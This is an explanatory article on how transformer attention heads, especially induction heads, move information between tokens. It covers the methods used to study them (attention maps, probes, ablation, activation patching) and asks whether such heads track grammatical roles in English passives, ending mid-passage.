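# Induction heads and how attention tracks grammatical dependencies in transformers

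## Attention, grammatical roles and the tools used to study them

"The lawyer saved the author" and "The author was saved by the lawyer" describe the same event. The lawyer does the saving in both, but the grammatical subject is "the lawyer" in the first sentence and "the author" in the second. English speakers work this out from word order and the words "was" and "by". A transformer language model, the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, has the same cues.

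Attention heads carry information from one word to another inside a transformer. At each word, a head gives some words more weight than others and copies information mainly from those. The best understood kind is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the model more likely to predict the word that followed it. Other heads seem to follow grammar, giving most of their weight at a verb to the verb's subject. This pattern alone doesn't show that the model uses these heads to work out who did what, or that they cause the error when it misreads a passive. A head can give most of its weight to the right word but copy nothing useful from it, or copy something useful that no later part of the model uses.

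### Subjects, agents and the English passive

Subject and object are grammatical positions. An English subject normally comes before its verb and agrees with it in number ("the author was", "the authors were"), and an object normally follows the verb. Agent and patient are roles in the event, which linguists call thematic roles. The agent acts, and the patient is acted on. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains thematic roles using the phrase "who did what to whom". In an active clause with an action verb, the subject is usually the agent, so a model that treated subject and agent as the same thing would be right most of the time but would go wrong on passives, where the subject is usually the patient.

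*Fear and Loathing of the English Passive* (Pullum, 2014) describes the most familiar kind of passive. A form of "be" comes before a past participle (called a passive participle in this use), the object of the active sentence becomes the subject, and the old subject moves into a phrase that begins with "by". This by-phrase is usually optional, and a clause is called a long passive if it has one and a short passive if it doesn't. A short passive such as "The author was saved" implies that someone or something did the saving without identifying who or what, so it has no agent word for an attention head to attend to.

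The cues for the passive are not fully reliable. Language Log's *The passive in English* points out that a regular verb's past participle has the same form as its past tense, so "saved" looks identical in active and passive sentences. Irregular verbs such as "write" can have distinct forms ("wrote" and "written"). "Was" also appears in active sentences, such as "The author was saving the lawyer", and "by" can introduce a time or a method, as in "saved by Friday" or "saved by luck". Some passives have no "be", including "The author got saved" and passive clauses that modify a noun. "The author saved by the lawyer sent flowers" contains such a clause and starts exactly like an active sentence.

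Pullum adds two cautions relevant to building test sentences. Active and passive versions share a core meaning, but negation and quantifiers can make them differ. In one of Pullum's examples, it is true that many Americans didn't support Obama, but the passive version, "Obama was not supported by many Americans", is false, because many others did support him. Pullum also objects to the schoolbook definition in which the passive subject "receives the action", because many passives report no action. "J is followed by K", an example from Language Log, describes no action but is passive because of its syntax. The labels "agent" and "patient" fit a verb like "save" well but a verb like "know" badly, which is a good reason to test roles with action verbs.

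It also helps if the sentence is reversible, meaning that either participant could plausibly be the agent. A lawyer could save an author or be saved by one, so a reader can only work out who saved whom from the grammar. "The ball was thrown by John" is not reversible because a ball can't throw a person, so a model could identify the agent from the nouns alone.

To check whether an attention head tracks grammar, researchers compare its attention with grammatical dependencies, which are labelled links between two words produced by parsers or human annotators. Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme that covers many languages, provides a widely used set of labels. Its *nsubj:pass* label marks the subject of a passive clause, such as "Dole" in "Dole was defeated by Clinton", and *obl:agent* marks the agent in the by-phrase, here "Clinton". A head that follows *nsubj:pass* is tracking the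 subject, which in a passive clause is usually the patient.

### From words to a prediction

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The same word can be split differently depending on whether a space comes before it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give the example of "Ralph", which is a single token after a space but often splits into "R" and "alph" without one. In the examples below, each word is one token.

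The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and from then on keeps one running vector at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer reads from the stream and adds to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with a normalisation step left out, a layer takes the stream h and computes

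h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the layer's set of parallel attention heads, and MLP is a small feed-forward network. Because every step is an addition, the residual stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have written. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream to a communication channel because what one layer writes stays available to all later layers, unless a later component cancels it by writing the opposite.

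After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at each position by a final matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. In a GPT-style model, the vector at each position is used to predict the next token. Given "The author was saved by the", a good model spreads probability across words for people and things that could plausibly save someone.

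The MLP works on each position separately, so it can transform the vector at "saved" but can't bring in information from "author". Only attention moves information between positions. If the vector at "saved" comes to hold any information about the author, an attention head put it there, which is why research on how models link words often focuses on attention.

### What one head computes

The formula comes from the paper that introduced the transformer, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

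Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

At every position, the head computes three short vectors from the residual stream. The query represents the information relevant to that position, the key represents the information available there, and the value contains the information that can be passed to other positions. The head scores how well one position's query matches another's key by taking their dot product (multiply matching entries, then add up), with larger values meaning better matches. It then divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. If the vector entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so raw scores tend to be larger in magnitude when the vectors have more entries. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large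 scores would push the softmax into a range where learning stalls.

This example, with invented numbers, uses the four-token input "The author was saved" and an attention head at the last token. The vectors have 4 dimensions, so √d = 2, and the query at "saved" is (2, 1, 0, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
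| author | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.64 |
| was | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| saved | (−1, 0, 1, 0) | −2 | −1 | 0.03 |

The softmax produces the last column by raising e to the power of each score (1.00, 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37) and dividing each result by the total, 11.48. The head at "saved" attends mostly to "author".

The head then copies information to the verb's position. Suppose its matrices turn the stream at "author" into (1, 0), the stream at "was" into (0, 1), and the other two into (0, 0). Later layers read the first number as "author" and the second as "was". The head multiplies each of the four vectors by its attention weight, adds the results, and writes the sum, (0.64, 0.24), into the residual stream at "saved". That position now holds a lot of information about the author and a little about the auxiliary.

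If the attention weights stay the same but the head instead copies (0.1, 0) from "author" and (0, 2) from "was", the output becomes (0.06, 0.47). A plot of the weights would still show the verb attending to its subject, even though nearly all of the output would come from "was".

Elhage and colleagues built their account of attention on this separation. They multiply a head's four weight matrices together in pairs. Write x for the residual stream at a position, i for the position where the head is working and j for a position it might look at:

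score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / √d

copied from j = (W_O W_V) xⱼ

An attention head's query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. Its value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the attended position and in what form. One way to see that the two circuits are separable is to run the model once, record every attention weight, and run it again with those weights frozen. In an attention-only model, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

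The split also has a drawback, which Elhage and colleagues observed in small models. The current position affects how much a head copies from the position it attends to, but not what it copies. Suppose a head raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" promote both "mind" and "bay". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

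A layer holds many heads. The original transformer had eight per layer, each with vectors of length 64 inside a stream of length 512, and their outputs add together. This makes a single head's weights an even weaker guide to what reaches the stream. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) argues that an analysis should count the size of the copied vector as well as the weight on it, because a large weight on a tiny vector changes the output very little. *Contribution Weights* (2026) also accounts for direction, by measuring how far each weighted vector points the same way as the combined output of all the heads. By this measure, a token can have a high weight but a zero or negative contribution.

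### Looking back and looking both ways

In the worked example, "saved" was the last token, so there were no later tokens for the head to attend to. In a GPT-style model, every token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model is trained to predict the next token, and if it could attend to later positions, it would just copy the answer. To prevent this, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero.

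Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, wanted a model that could use the words on both sides of a token. Plain next-word prediction doesn't allow this, because over several layers a word could indirectly influence its own prediction. So they picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to recover the originals. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. This objective doesn't require hiding the words to the right, so every position can attend to every other.

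The difference matters a great deal for passives. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", the subject comes before the verb and the agent comes after it. At "saved", a left-to-right model can attend back to "author" but not ahead to "lawyer", because the mask blocks attention to later tokens. The model can only link the verb to its agent at "lawyer" or a later token. If a GPT-2 attention map shows no weight from a passive verb to its agent, that is therefore not a sign of failure.

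"The author saved the lawyer" and "The author was saved by the lawyer" begin with the same two tokens, so in a left-to-right model the vectors at "author" are identical at every layer and can't encode whether the author is the agent or the patient. If the model represents the author's role, it does so at a later position, such as "was", "saved", or the end of the sentence, where a question about the role might come. In BERT, the vector at "author" can draw on the whole sentence, so it can encode the role. Findings about roles in one kind of model don't necessarily apply to the other, so it helps to check which kind each experiment used before comparing results.

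### Reading weights and training probes

The easiest way to study a head is to read its attention weights. A researcher runs the model on many parsed sentences and counts how often the head's largest weight at a verb falls on the verb's subject. This can show which words the head attends to, but not what it copies or whether the model's output depends on it. Barez and colleagues recount a debate, ongoing since 2019, over whether attention is enough to explain what happens inside a model.

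Even where a head attends can be hard to interpret. A head that always attended two tokens back would find the subject from "saved" in "The author was saved" without using any grammar, so the count needs to be compared with fixed-distance rules. Beyond the first layer, the vector at "author" also contains information that earlier heads added from other positions. Similarly, a head that attends to "saved" may be retrieving information about the author that another head added there.

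Researchers use probes to study the vectors themselves. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a vector, such as whether the noun at that position is an agent or a patient. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors contain that information in a form a classifier can extract. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual worry about this inference, that a more complex probe may pick up features the network never uses. A simple linear probe lowers that risk but doesn't remove it, because a probe can only show that information is present, not that the model relies on it.

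Probes have a second weakness, which matters for the lawyer and author example. An "agent" probe trained only on active sentences can score perfectly by detecting subjects. A high score is evidence about roles only if the training and test sets include passives, preferably reversible ones.

### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a head matters, researchers have to intervene on it. In ablation, they remove a component's output and check what breaks. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a model. If ablating a head ruins the model's answers about who saved whom, the answers depended on the head, but ablation doesn't show how. A head's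 output carries many kinds of information at once, perhaps including that the text is English or that a verb has just appeared, and ablation removes all of them together.

Ablation can also make an important head look minor, because in some circuits backup heads that normally do little take over when the main head is removed. One study cited by Heimersheim and Nanda found that the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining drop is visible but much smaller than the head's contribution in the intact model.

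Activation patching is more selective. Instead of deleting a head's output, the researcher replaces it with the same head's output from a run on a different input. The explainer in *PatchLens* (2026) counts two prompts and three runs: one run on each prompt, and a third on one of them with a piece of the other inserted. The two prompts should form a minimal pair, differing only in the feature under study. The active and passive sentences from the opening make a poor pair here because they have different lengths and their tokens don't line up. Two passives work better:

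1. Run the model on "The author was saved by the lawyer. The one who did the saving was the", and record how far the logit for "lawyer" exceeds the logit for "author".
2. Run it on the same text with "author" and "lawyer" swapped in the first sentence, and save the output of every head.
3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the output saved from the swapped prompt.
4. Compare the logit difference with the one from step 1, and repeat for the other heads.

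Suppose the difference is +3 in the original run and −3 in the swapped run, and patching one head lowers it from +3 to +1. The head's effect is then 2, a third of the gap of 6 between the two runs. Features the prompts share, such as the language, the topic and the passive construction, stay constant, so the change must come from something that differs between them.

Swapping the nouns changes both who acted and which word comes second, so a head that only carries the identity of the second word would also show up in this experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several kinds of altered prompt because the choice of prompts determines what a patch can detect.

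The direction of the patch also matters. Inserting altered material into the original run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether a component is necessary. Inserting original material into the altered run, or denoising, tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose a model needs two heads together to identify the agent, one carrying information about "was saved" and the other about "by". Restoring either head alone has no effect, so only noising shows that both are involved. If either head is enough on its own, noising one changes nothing, but denoising identifies both.

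Patching one head at a time can also miss interactions between heads. A head might add 0.5 to the right answer in one experiment and a different amount once an earlier head has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, studied such interactions in 185 runs of three models. In 171 of the runs, the interaction they had predicted was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched two sites at once. They also directly tested one well-known pair of heads in GPT-2 small, where changing the earlier head shifted the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. Measurements on single heads can therefore still hold when other heads change, but researchers have to check whether they do.

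A circuit is a set of components that patching and ablation together identify as carrying out a behaviour. Ideally, it is both necessary and sufficient for that behaviour. In practice, Barez and colleagues write, it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour, and other components account for the rest. A circuit is also tied to the prompts used to find it, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment to learn whether a circuit for "The author was saved by the lawyer" also operates in "The author got saved".

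## How early attention layers and induction heads pass information between tokens

In its simplest form, the circuit behind induction heads consists of two attention heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues found it while analyzing transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLPs.

### The two steps

Suppose a GPT-style model receives these ten tokens:

*The lawyer Ortiz saved the author and then the lawyer*

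"Ortiz" is a sensible prediction for the next token, because it followed "lawyer" the first time. The circuit produces this prediction in two steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. At "Ortiz", it adds a record to the residual stream that the previous token was "lawyer". At "saved", it adds a record that the previous token was "Ortiz", and so on.
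2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "lawyer" matches any position with a record of "lawyer". Only "Ortiz" has one, so the head attends mostly to "Ortiz", copies its identity and raises its logit.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the general rule as A B … A → B, where A and B can be any tokens. A model can memorise during training that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it can't memorise which name follows "lawyer" in a text it has never seen.

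Before "lawyer" appears a second time, the previous-token head adds the identity of the first "lawyer" to the residual stream at "Ortiz", which already contains the identity of "Ortiz" itself. At the second "lawyer", the induction head's QK circuit uses the stored identity of the previous token to determine where to attend, and its OV circuit copies the identity of "Ortiz".

The head attends from the second "lawyer" to "Ortiz" only because an earlier head moved information from the first "lawyer" to "Ortiz". The later head's attention map is easy to misread because it shows a strong link to "Ortiz" and almost no weight on the first "lawyer".

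### K-composition, and why one layer is not enough

A later head can read an earlier head's output through its own queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it copies. The standard induction circuit uses K-composition, because the induction head computes its keys from the residual stream, which already includes the previous-token head's output.

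A little algebra shows what this adds. Let x be the original token vectors, P the previous-token head's OV matrix, and M the induction head's QK matrix. If the previous-token head puts all its weight on the previous token, the stream at position j becomes

xⱼ + P xⱼ₋₁

Leaving out other heads and positional information, and using only the current token's own vector for the query, the induction head's score is

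score(i, j) = (xᵢᵀ M xⱼ + xᵢᵀ M P xⱼ₋₁) / √d

The term with xⱼ compares the current token, at position i, with the token at position j. The term with xⱼ₋₁ compares the current token with the one just before position j, which is the comparison induction needs. When the second "lawyer" is at position i and "Ortiz" is at position j, this term compares the second "lawyer" with the first.

For the circuit to work, the combined matrix MP must give high scores to pairs of identical tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested this by checking the matrix's eigenvalues, which tend to be positive when a matrix matches vectors to themselves. In the two-layer model they studied, the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both this matrix and their OV circuits. They treat this as good evidence rather than proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some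 identical pairs.

A one-layer model has no xⱼ₋₁ term, so the score for "Ortiz" depends on the words "lawyer" and "Ortiz" and perhaps on their positions, but not on the word before "Ortiz". The head would give "Ortiz" the same score if the text began "The author Ortiz". Adding a previous-token head to the same layer wouldn't help, because all heads in a layer read the stream before any of them writes to it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) mentions one theoretical exception, in which a single layer can do the task if the model's vectors become exponentially longer.

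One-layer models learn a cruder substitute for induction heads. Their heads attend to earlier tokens that often follow the current token in the training data, and raise the probability that those tokens come next. If "Ortiz" appeared earlier, such a head might predict it after "lawyer" because surnames often follow job titles, but it would do badly on text where the training statistics don't apply.

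An induction head can also work without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism, which uses Q-composition. An earlier head attends from the second "lawyer" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This only works in models that store positions in the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. Finding an induction head therefore doesn't show that a previous-token head supplies its keys.

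Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the two-head account in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. His team replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised patterns and measured how much of the performance lost by removing each head these patterns recovered. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%. Adding matches on the last two tokens recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter unrecovered.

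### How sharply the head attends

The induction head's softmax makes every position compete for attention. If the matching position has a score of s after scaling and n other positions have a score of 0, the match receives

weight = eˢ / (eˢ + n)

In the ten-token example, suppose "Ortiz" scores 6 and the other nine positions score 0. Since e⁶ is about 403, "Ortiz" receives 403 / 412, or about 0.98 of the attention. If all the other positions still scored 0, the same score would give "Ortiz" only about 0.80 in a 100-token text and 0.29 in a 1,000-token text. To keep 0.98 at 100 tokens, the matching score would have to rise from 6 to about 8.4.

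Several positions can also match. If an earlier sentence had mentioned "the lawyer Chen", then "Chen" and "Ortiz" would both score 6 and split nearly all the attention, so the head would make both names more likely predictions. Aoyama and colleagues describe work by Edelman and colleagues (2024) on synthetic sequences in which this splitting is useful. A head that attends to every token that has followed the current one so far can make the model's predictions reflect how often each has done so.

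Attention weights must sum to 1 even when no position matches. In the models Elhage and colleagues studied, induction heads then attend to the first token, a special start marker, and have little effect. A large weight on the first token usually means the head is doing little.

### Testing a head on random tokens

Researchers test for induction by giving the model a block of random tokens and then repeating the block, so that the model can predict the second copy only by using the first. Ordinary text is a poor test because "Ortiz" might be likely after "lawyer" for reasons other than having followed it earlier.

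The prefix-matching score measures whether a head attends to the right place. For a block of n tokens shown twice, Aoyama and colleagues define it as

(1/n) Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n

where a(i, k) is the attention weight from position i to position k. Take the block "river seven blue cat", so that n = 4. The fifth token is the second "river", and 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, so the formula checks how much the head attends to "seven". A perfect head scores 1. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found prefix-matching scores between 0.869 and 0.978, against about 0.011 for a random head.

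The copying score measures whether a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues run the head on 25 random tokens and multiply its output by the model's unembedding matrix, which gives the head's direct effect on each logit. They subtract the average effect and keep only the positive values. The score is the attended token's share of the total increase among those 25 tokens, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

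A head can pass one test and fail the other, because prefix matching depends on the QK circuit and copying on the OV circuit. Heads that copy without prefix matching are common. Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying, even though a one-layer model can't form ordinary induction heads.

The opposite also happens. Olsson and colleagues picked out three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters:

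| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

When the model translates a sentence, the translation head attends to the word in the original sentence whose translation should come next. The head doesn't always directly raise the translated word's logit, and Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers complete the translation. The copying score would not capture this indirect effect because it only measures a head's direct effect on the logits.

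Some heads attend to the right token and then make the model less likely to predict it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in a normally trained model suppressed the correct token. In a model they trained without any reward for copying, six of the top ten did. All of these heads would count as induction heads by prefix-matching score alone.

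Many later studies still choose induction heads by prefix matching alone, partly because it is easy to compute, and then use ablation to check whether the model relies on them.

### The case Olsson and colleagues made in 2022

Researchers became interested in induction heads because they seemed to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its input to improve its predictions without changing its weights. Many researchers measure this ability with few-shot tests, in which the prompt contains several solved examples of a task and the model has to solve another. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, comparing the model's loss at the 50th token of a text with its loss at the 500th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss at the 500th token means that the extra context helped.

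The models' loss was lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, and this gap jumped early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). At a gap of 0.4 nats, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. The gap stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, in models ranging from two layers to 13 billion parameters.

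Induction heads appeared during the same period, along with a bump in the training loss. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much from the extra context. Olsson and colleagues offered this shared timing as the first of six lines of evidence, drawn from 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations.

The timing could be a coincidence, so they also changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's key, so a single head can match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did show the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. Together with the algebra above, this is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models don't show the jump because they lack the shifted key.

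Ablation gave the strongest evidence. When researchers removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the improvement from context disappeared. They held every attention pattern fixed while doing this, so the results understate the role of previous-token heads. A previous-token head contributes to the circuit mainly by shaping the induction head's attention, and removing it can't disrupt that attention when the patterns are fixed.

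In the ablations, removing most other heads increased measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues' explanation is that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or context, so context helps more when a model's general knowledge is damaged. A larger gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens can therefore come from a worse model.

Their remaining three arguments concern whether the findings extend to large models. First, they found heads that pass the random-token test but also do more abstract work, such as the translation and pattern-matching heads in the table. In a made-up classification task, the pattern-matching head put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. Second, they argued that the known mechanism could produce such behaviour if heads matched similar tokens instead of identical ones. Third, their measurements looked much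 the same in small and large models.

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as causal for small attention-only models but mainly correlational for large ones, where they ran no ablations because of the cost. Larger models have room for many other pairs of heads that work together across layers, and these could have formed during the same period of training. Other mechanisms could also have taken over later in training while the gap stayed at 0.4 nats.

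### What has to form first

The sudden jump needs explaining, since gradient descent changes weights in small steps. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied it in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by controlling parts of the circuit during training. As Demidov and Goswami explain in *Induction* (2024), the researchers trained a model on handwritten characters paired with labels. Each input contained several image–label pairs followed by a query image, and the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. The researchers "clamped" selected computations, holding them fixed while the rest of the model learned, and watched how the loss curve changed.

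They identified three parts:

- attending to the previous token and copying it forward
- matching the induction head's query to the right key
- copying the label from the attended position to the output

Clamping different combinations of these steps shifted the sudden drop in loss or largely removed it, possibly because each step is of little use without the others. For example, attending to the right label doesn't help a model that can't yet copy it. Progress on one step would then have little effect on the loss until the model learns the others. The experiment used a simple image task, so it doesn't show that language models learn the steps in the same way.

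An experiment by Şahin and colleagues supports the idea that previous-token information comes first in language models too. They took an early training checkpoint of a one-billion-parameter model that had previous-token heads in one layer but no strong prefix-matching heads up to that layer. They inserted that layer's output into a copy of the model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but the three heads that scored highest after the change were also among the top five in the fully trained model. Some heads may start with a slight tendency towards prefix matching that only shows once previous-token information is available.

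Şahin and colleagues also point out that previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word that the tokeniser has split. These heads could therefore form even in a model that never had to copy anything.

### Predicting when induction heads appear

Aoyama and colleagues asked whether the timing could be known before training starts. They trained GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes (the number of text chunks the model processes before each weight update) and context sizes (the number of tokens in each chunk), and recorded when prefix-matching scores began to climb. Their fitted formula is

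U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates before induction heads appear, B is the batch size and C is the context size. With 16 chunks of 1,024 tokens, it predicts about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context size cuts this to about 1,800 updates. Because each update now covers twice as much text, though, the total rises to about 60 million tokens. Larger batches have the same kind of effect, with fewer updates but more tokens.

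The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size did not significantly affect the timing. The constant in the formula probably isn't universal, since Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to also affect the timing.

Aoyama and colleagues varied how many chunks of training text contained a repeated bigram, a pair of neighbouring tokens such as "lawyer Ortiz" that occurs more than once. More repetition made the heads' prefix-matching scores climb faster and end higher, but had no significant effect on when they began to climb. No induction heads formed when only 30% of chunks contained repeated bigrams. None formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer either, perhaps because such short chunks rarely repeat anything. How reliably a pair repeats also matters, because copying the word that last followed "lawyer"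 doesn't help if a different word follows it each time.

### How much in-context learning depends on induction heads

Work since 2025 suggests that how much induction heads matter depends on what the model has to do with its context. They matter a great deal when it has to reproduce a sequence. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and measured the probability of every possible continuation. The chat-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma favoured the word that had followed the repeated word the first time.

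Removing the 100 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores weakened this preference. In the chat-tuned Qwen model, the probability of the following word fell from 0.0042 with only the top head removed to 0.0002 with 100 removed. Removing random heads usually raised the probability instead, so general damage alone doesn't explain the drop. Llama showed only a slight preference before any heads were removed, which suggests that a single repeated word among 500 is a weak cue for some models.

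In a second test, the prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy a new list. Only Llama and Qwen could do this reliably. Bajaj and colleagues found that removing induction heads hurt both models' copying more than removing random heads did.

Smaller models gave similar results on artificial sequences. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model also did much worse without them but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

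Even copying depends on MLPs as well as attention heads. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the top induction head from Pythia-70M, a small open model, lowered its score on a copying test by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

Results differ on few-shot tasks. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task, such as naming a country's capital. To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the head's recorded average. A head scored highly if this made the correct answer more likely.

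In seven of the 12 models Yin and Steinhardt studied, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads didn't overlap at all, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the scores used to identify the two kinds of heads were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching, the measure used for induction heads. An experiment that removes heads labeled as induction heads can therefore remove some function-vector heads as well. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa.

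With this control, removing induction heads from models above one billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it considerably. Olsson and colleagues instead measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, that difference depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the disparity shrank as models grew. The two measures capture different abilities, which explains much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 findings.

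Induction heads might still matter for few-shot learning as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high prefix-matching scores that later declined, while no head moved in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

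Şahin and colleagues tested a related idea by training a one-billion-parameter model with a loss that rewarded copying much less. They left out of the loss any token that completed a bigram already present in the text, which removed 31.7% of the training signal. Accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66% relative to a normal model, and only one head reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens barely affected copying in the first 5,000 steps, so the reduced training signal alone doesn't explain the drop.

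The altered model could still learn from examples when it couldn't copy the answer, as when a prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing and then asks about Egypt. It averaged 19.5% across 34 such tasks, against 20.6% for the normal model. The normal model got some answers right by repeating ones that happened to appear in the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded those cases, its average fell to 15.1%, while the altered model scored 22.1%. Function-vector heads also formed in the altered model.

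This kind of few-shot learning therefore does not require the sudden appearance of strong induction heads, at least at this scale. Induction heads could still play a smaller role, because weak prefix matching survived. Accuracy was also low on many tasks, and the main comparison used one training run of each kind.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same difference between function-vector heads and induction heads as Yin and Steinhardt, in newer models of up to 3 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads reduced the improvement between early and late tokens more. The damage from removing induction heads also grew with position in the text, while the damage from removing function-vector heads largely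 levelled off.

The balance between the two kinds of head depended on how the model was built. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary model, one that started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated some of them during training, and one that ran the same block of layers twice. The latter two relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model, both for few-shot tasks and for predicting later tokens. In the model with duplicated layers, ten of the twelve strongest prefix-matching heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

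## Whether induction heads carry grammatical relations

A strict induction head needs an earlier occurrence of the current token. No token repeats in "The author was saved by the lawyer" ("The" and "the" are different tokens), so at "saved" such a head has no match to attend to. To link "saved" to "author", a head's QK circuit has to give a high score to a pair of different words, even a verb and noun that never appeared together in training. It also has to score the right noun highest when there are several, as in "The author beside the judges was saved".

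Induction heads could still matter for grammar. Longer texts repeat words, so copying could push the model towards the right or wrong participant. Some heads might also perform a looser version of induction, matching words by grammar or meaning.

### When copying and grammar disagree

The text "The lawyer saved the author. The author was saved by the" should continue with "lawyer". But a strict induction head matches the final "the" with the only earlier lowercase "the", attends to the word after it, and promotes "author".

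Looser matching doesn't fix this. Şahin and colleagues found that the input vectors for "National" with and without a leading space had a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. A head might likewise treat "The" and "the" as near-matches. It would then find three matches, one followed by "lawyer" and two by "author", so it would still favour "author".

This is an illustration, not an experimental result, and other parts of the model could easily outweigh the head. It would also make a poor test. A model could answer "lawyer" just by avoiding the noun that the second sentence has already used. Asking about a role without naming either participant removes that shortcut:

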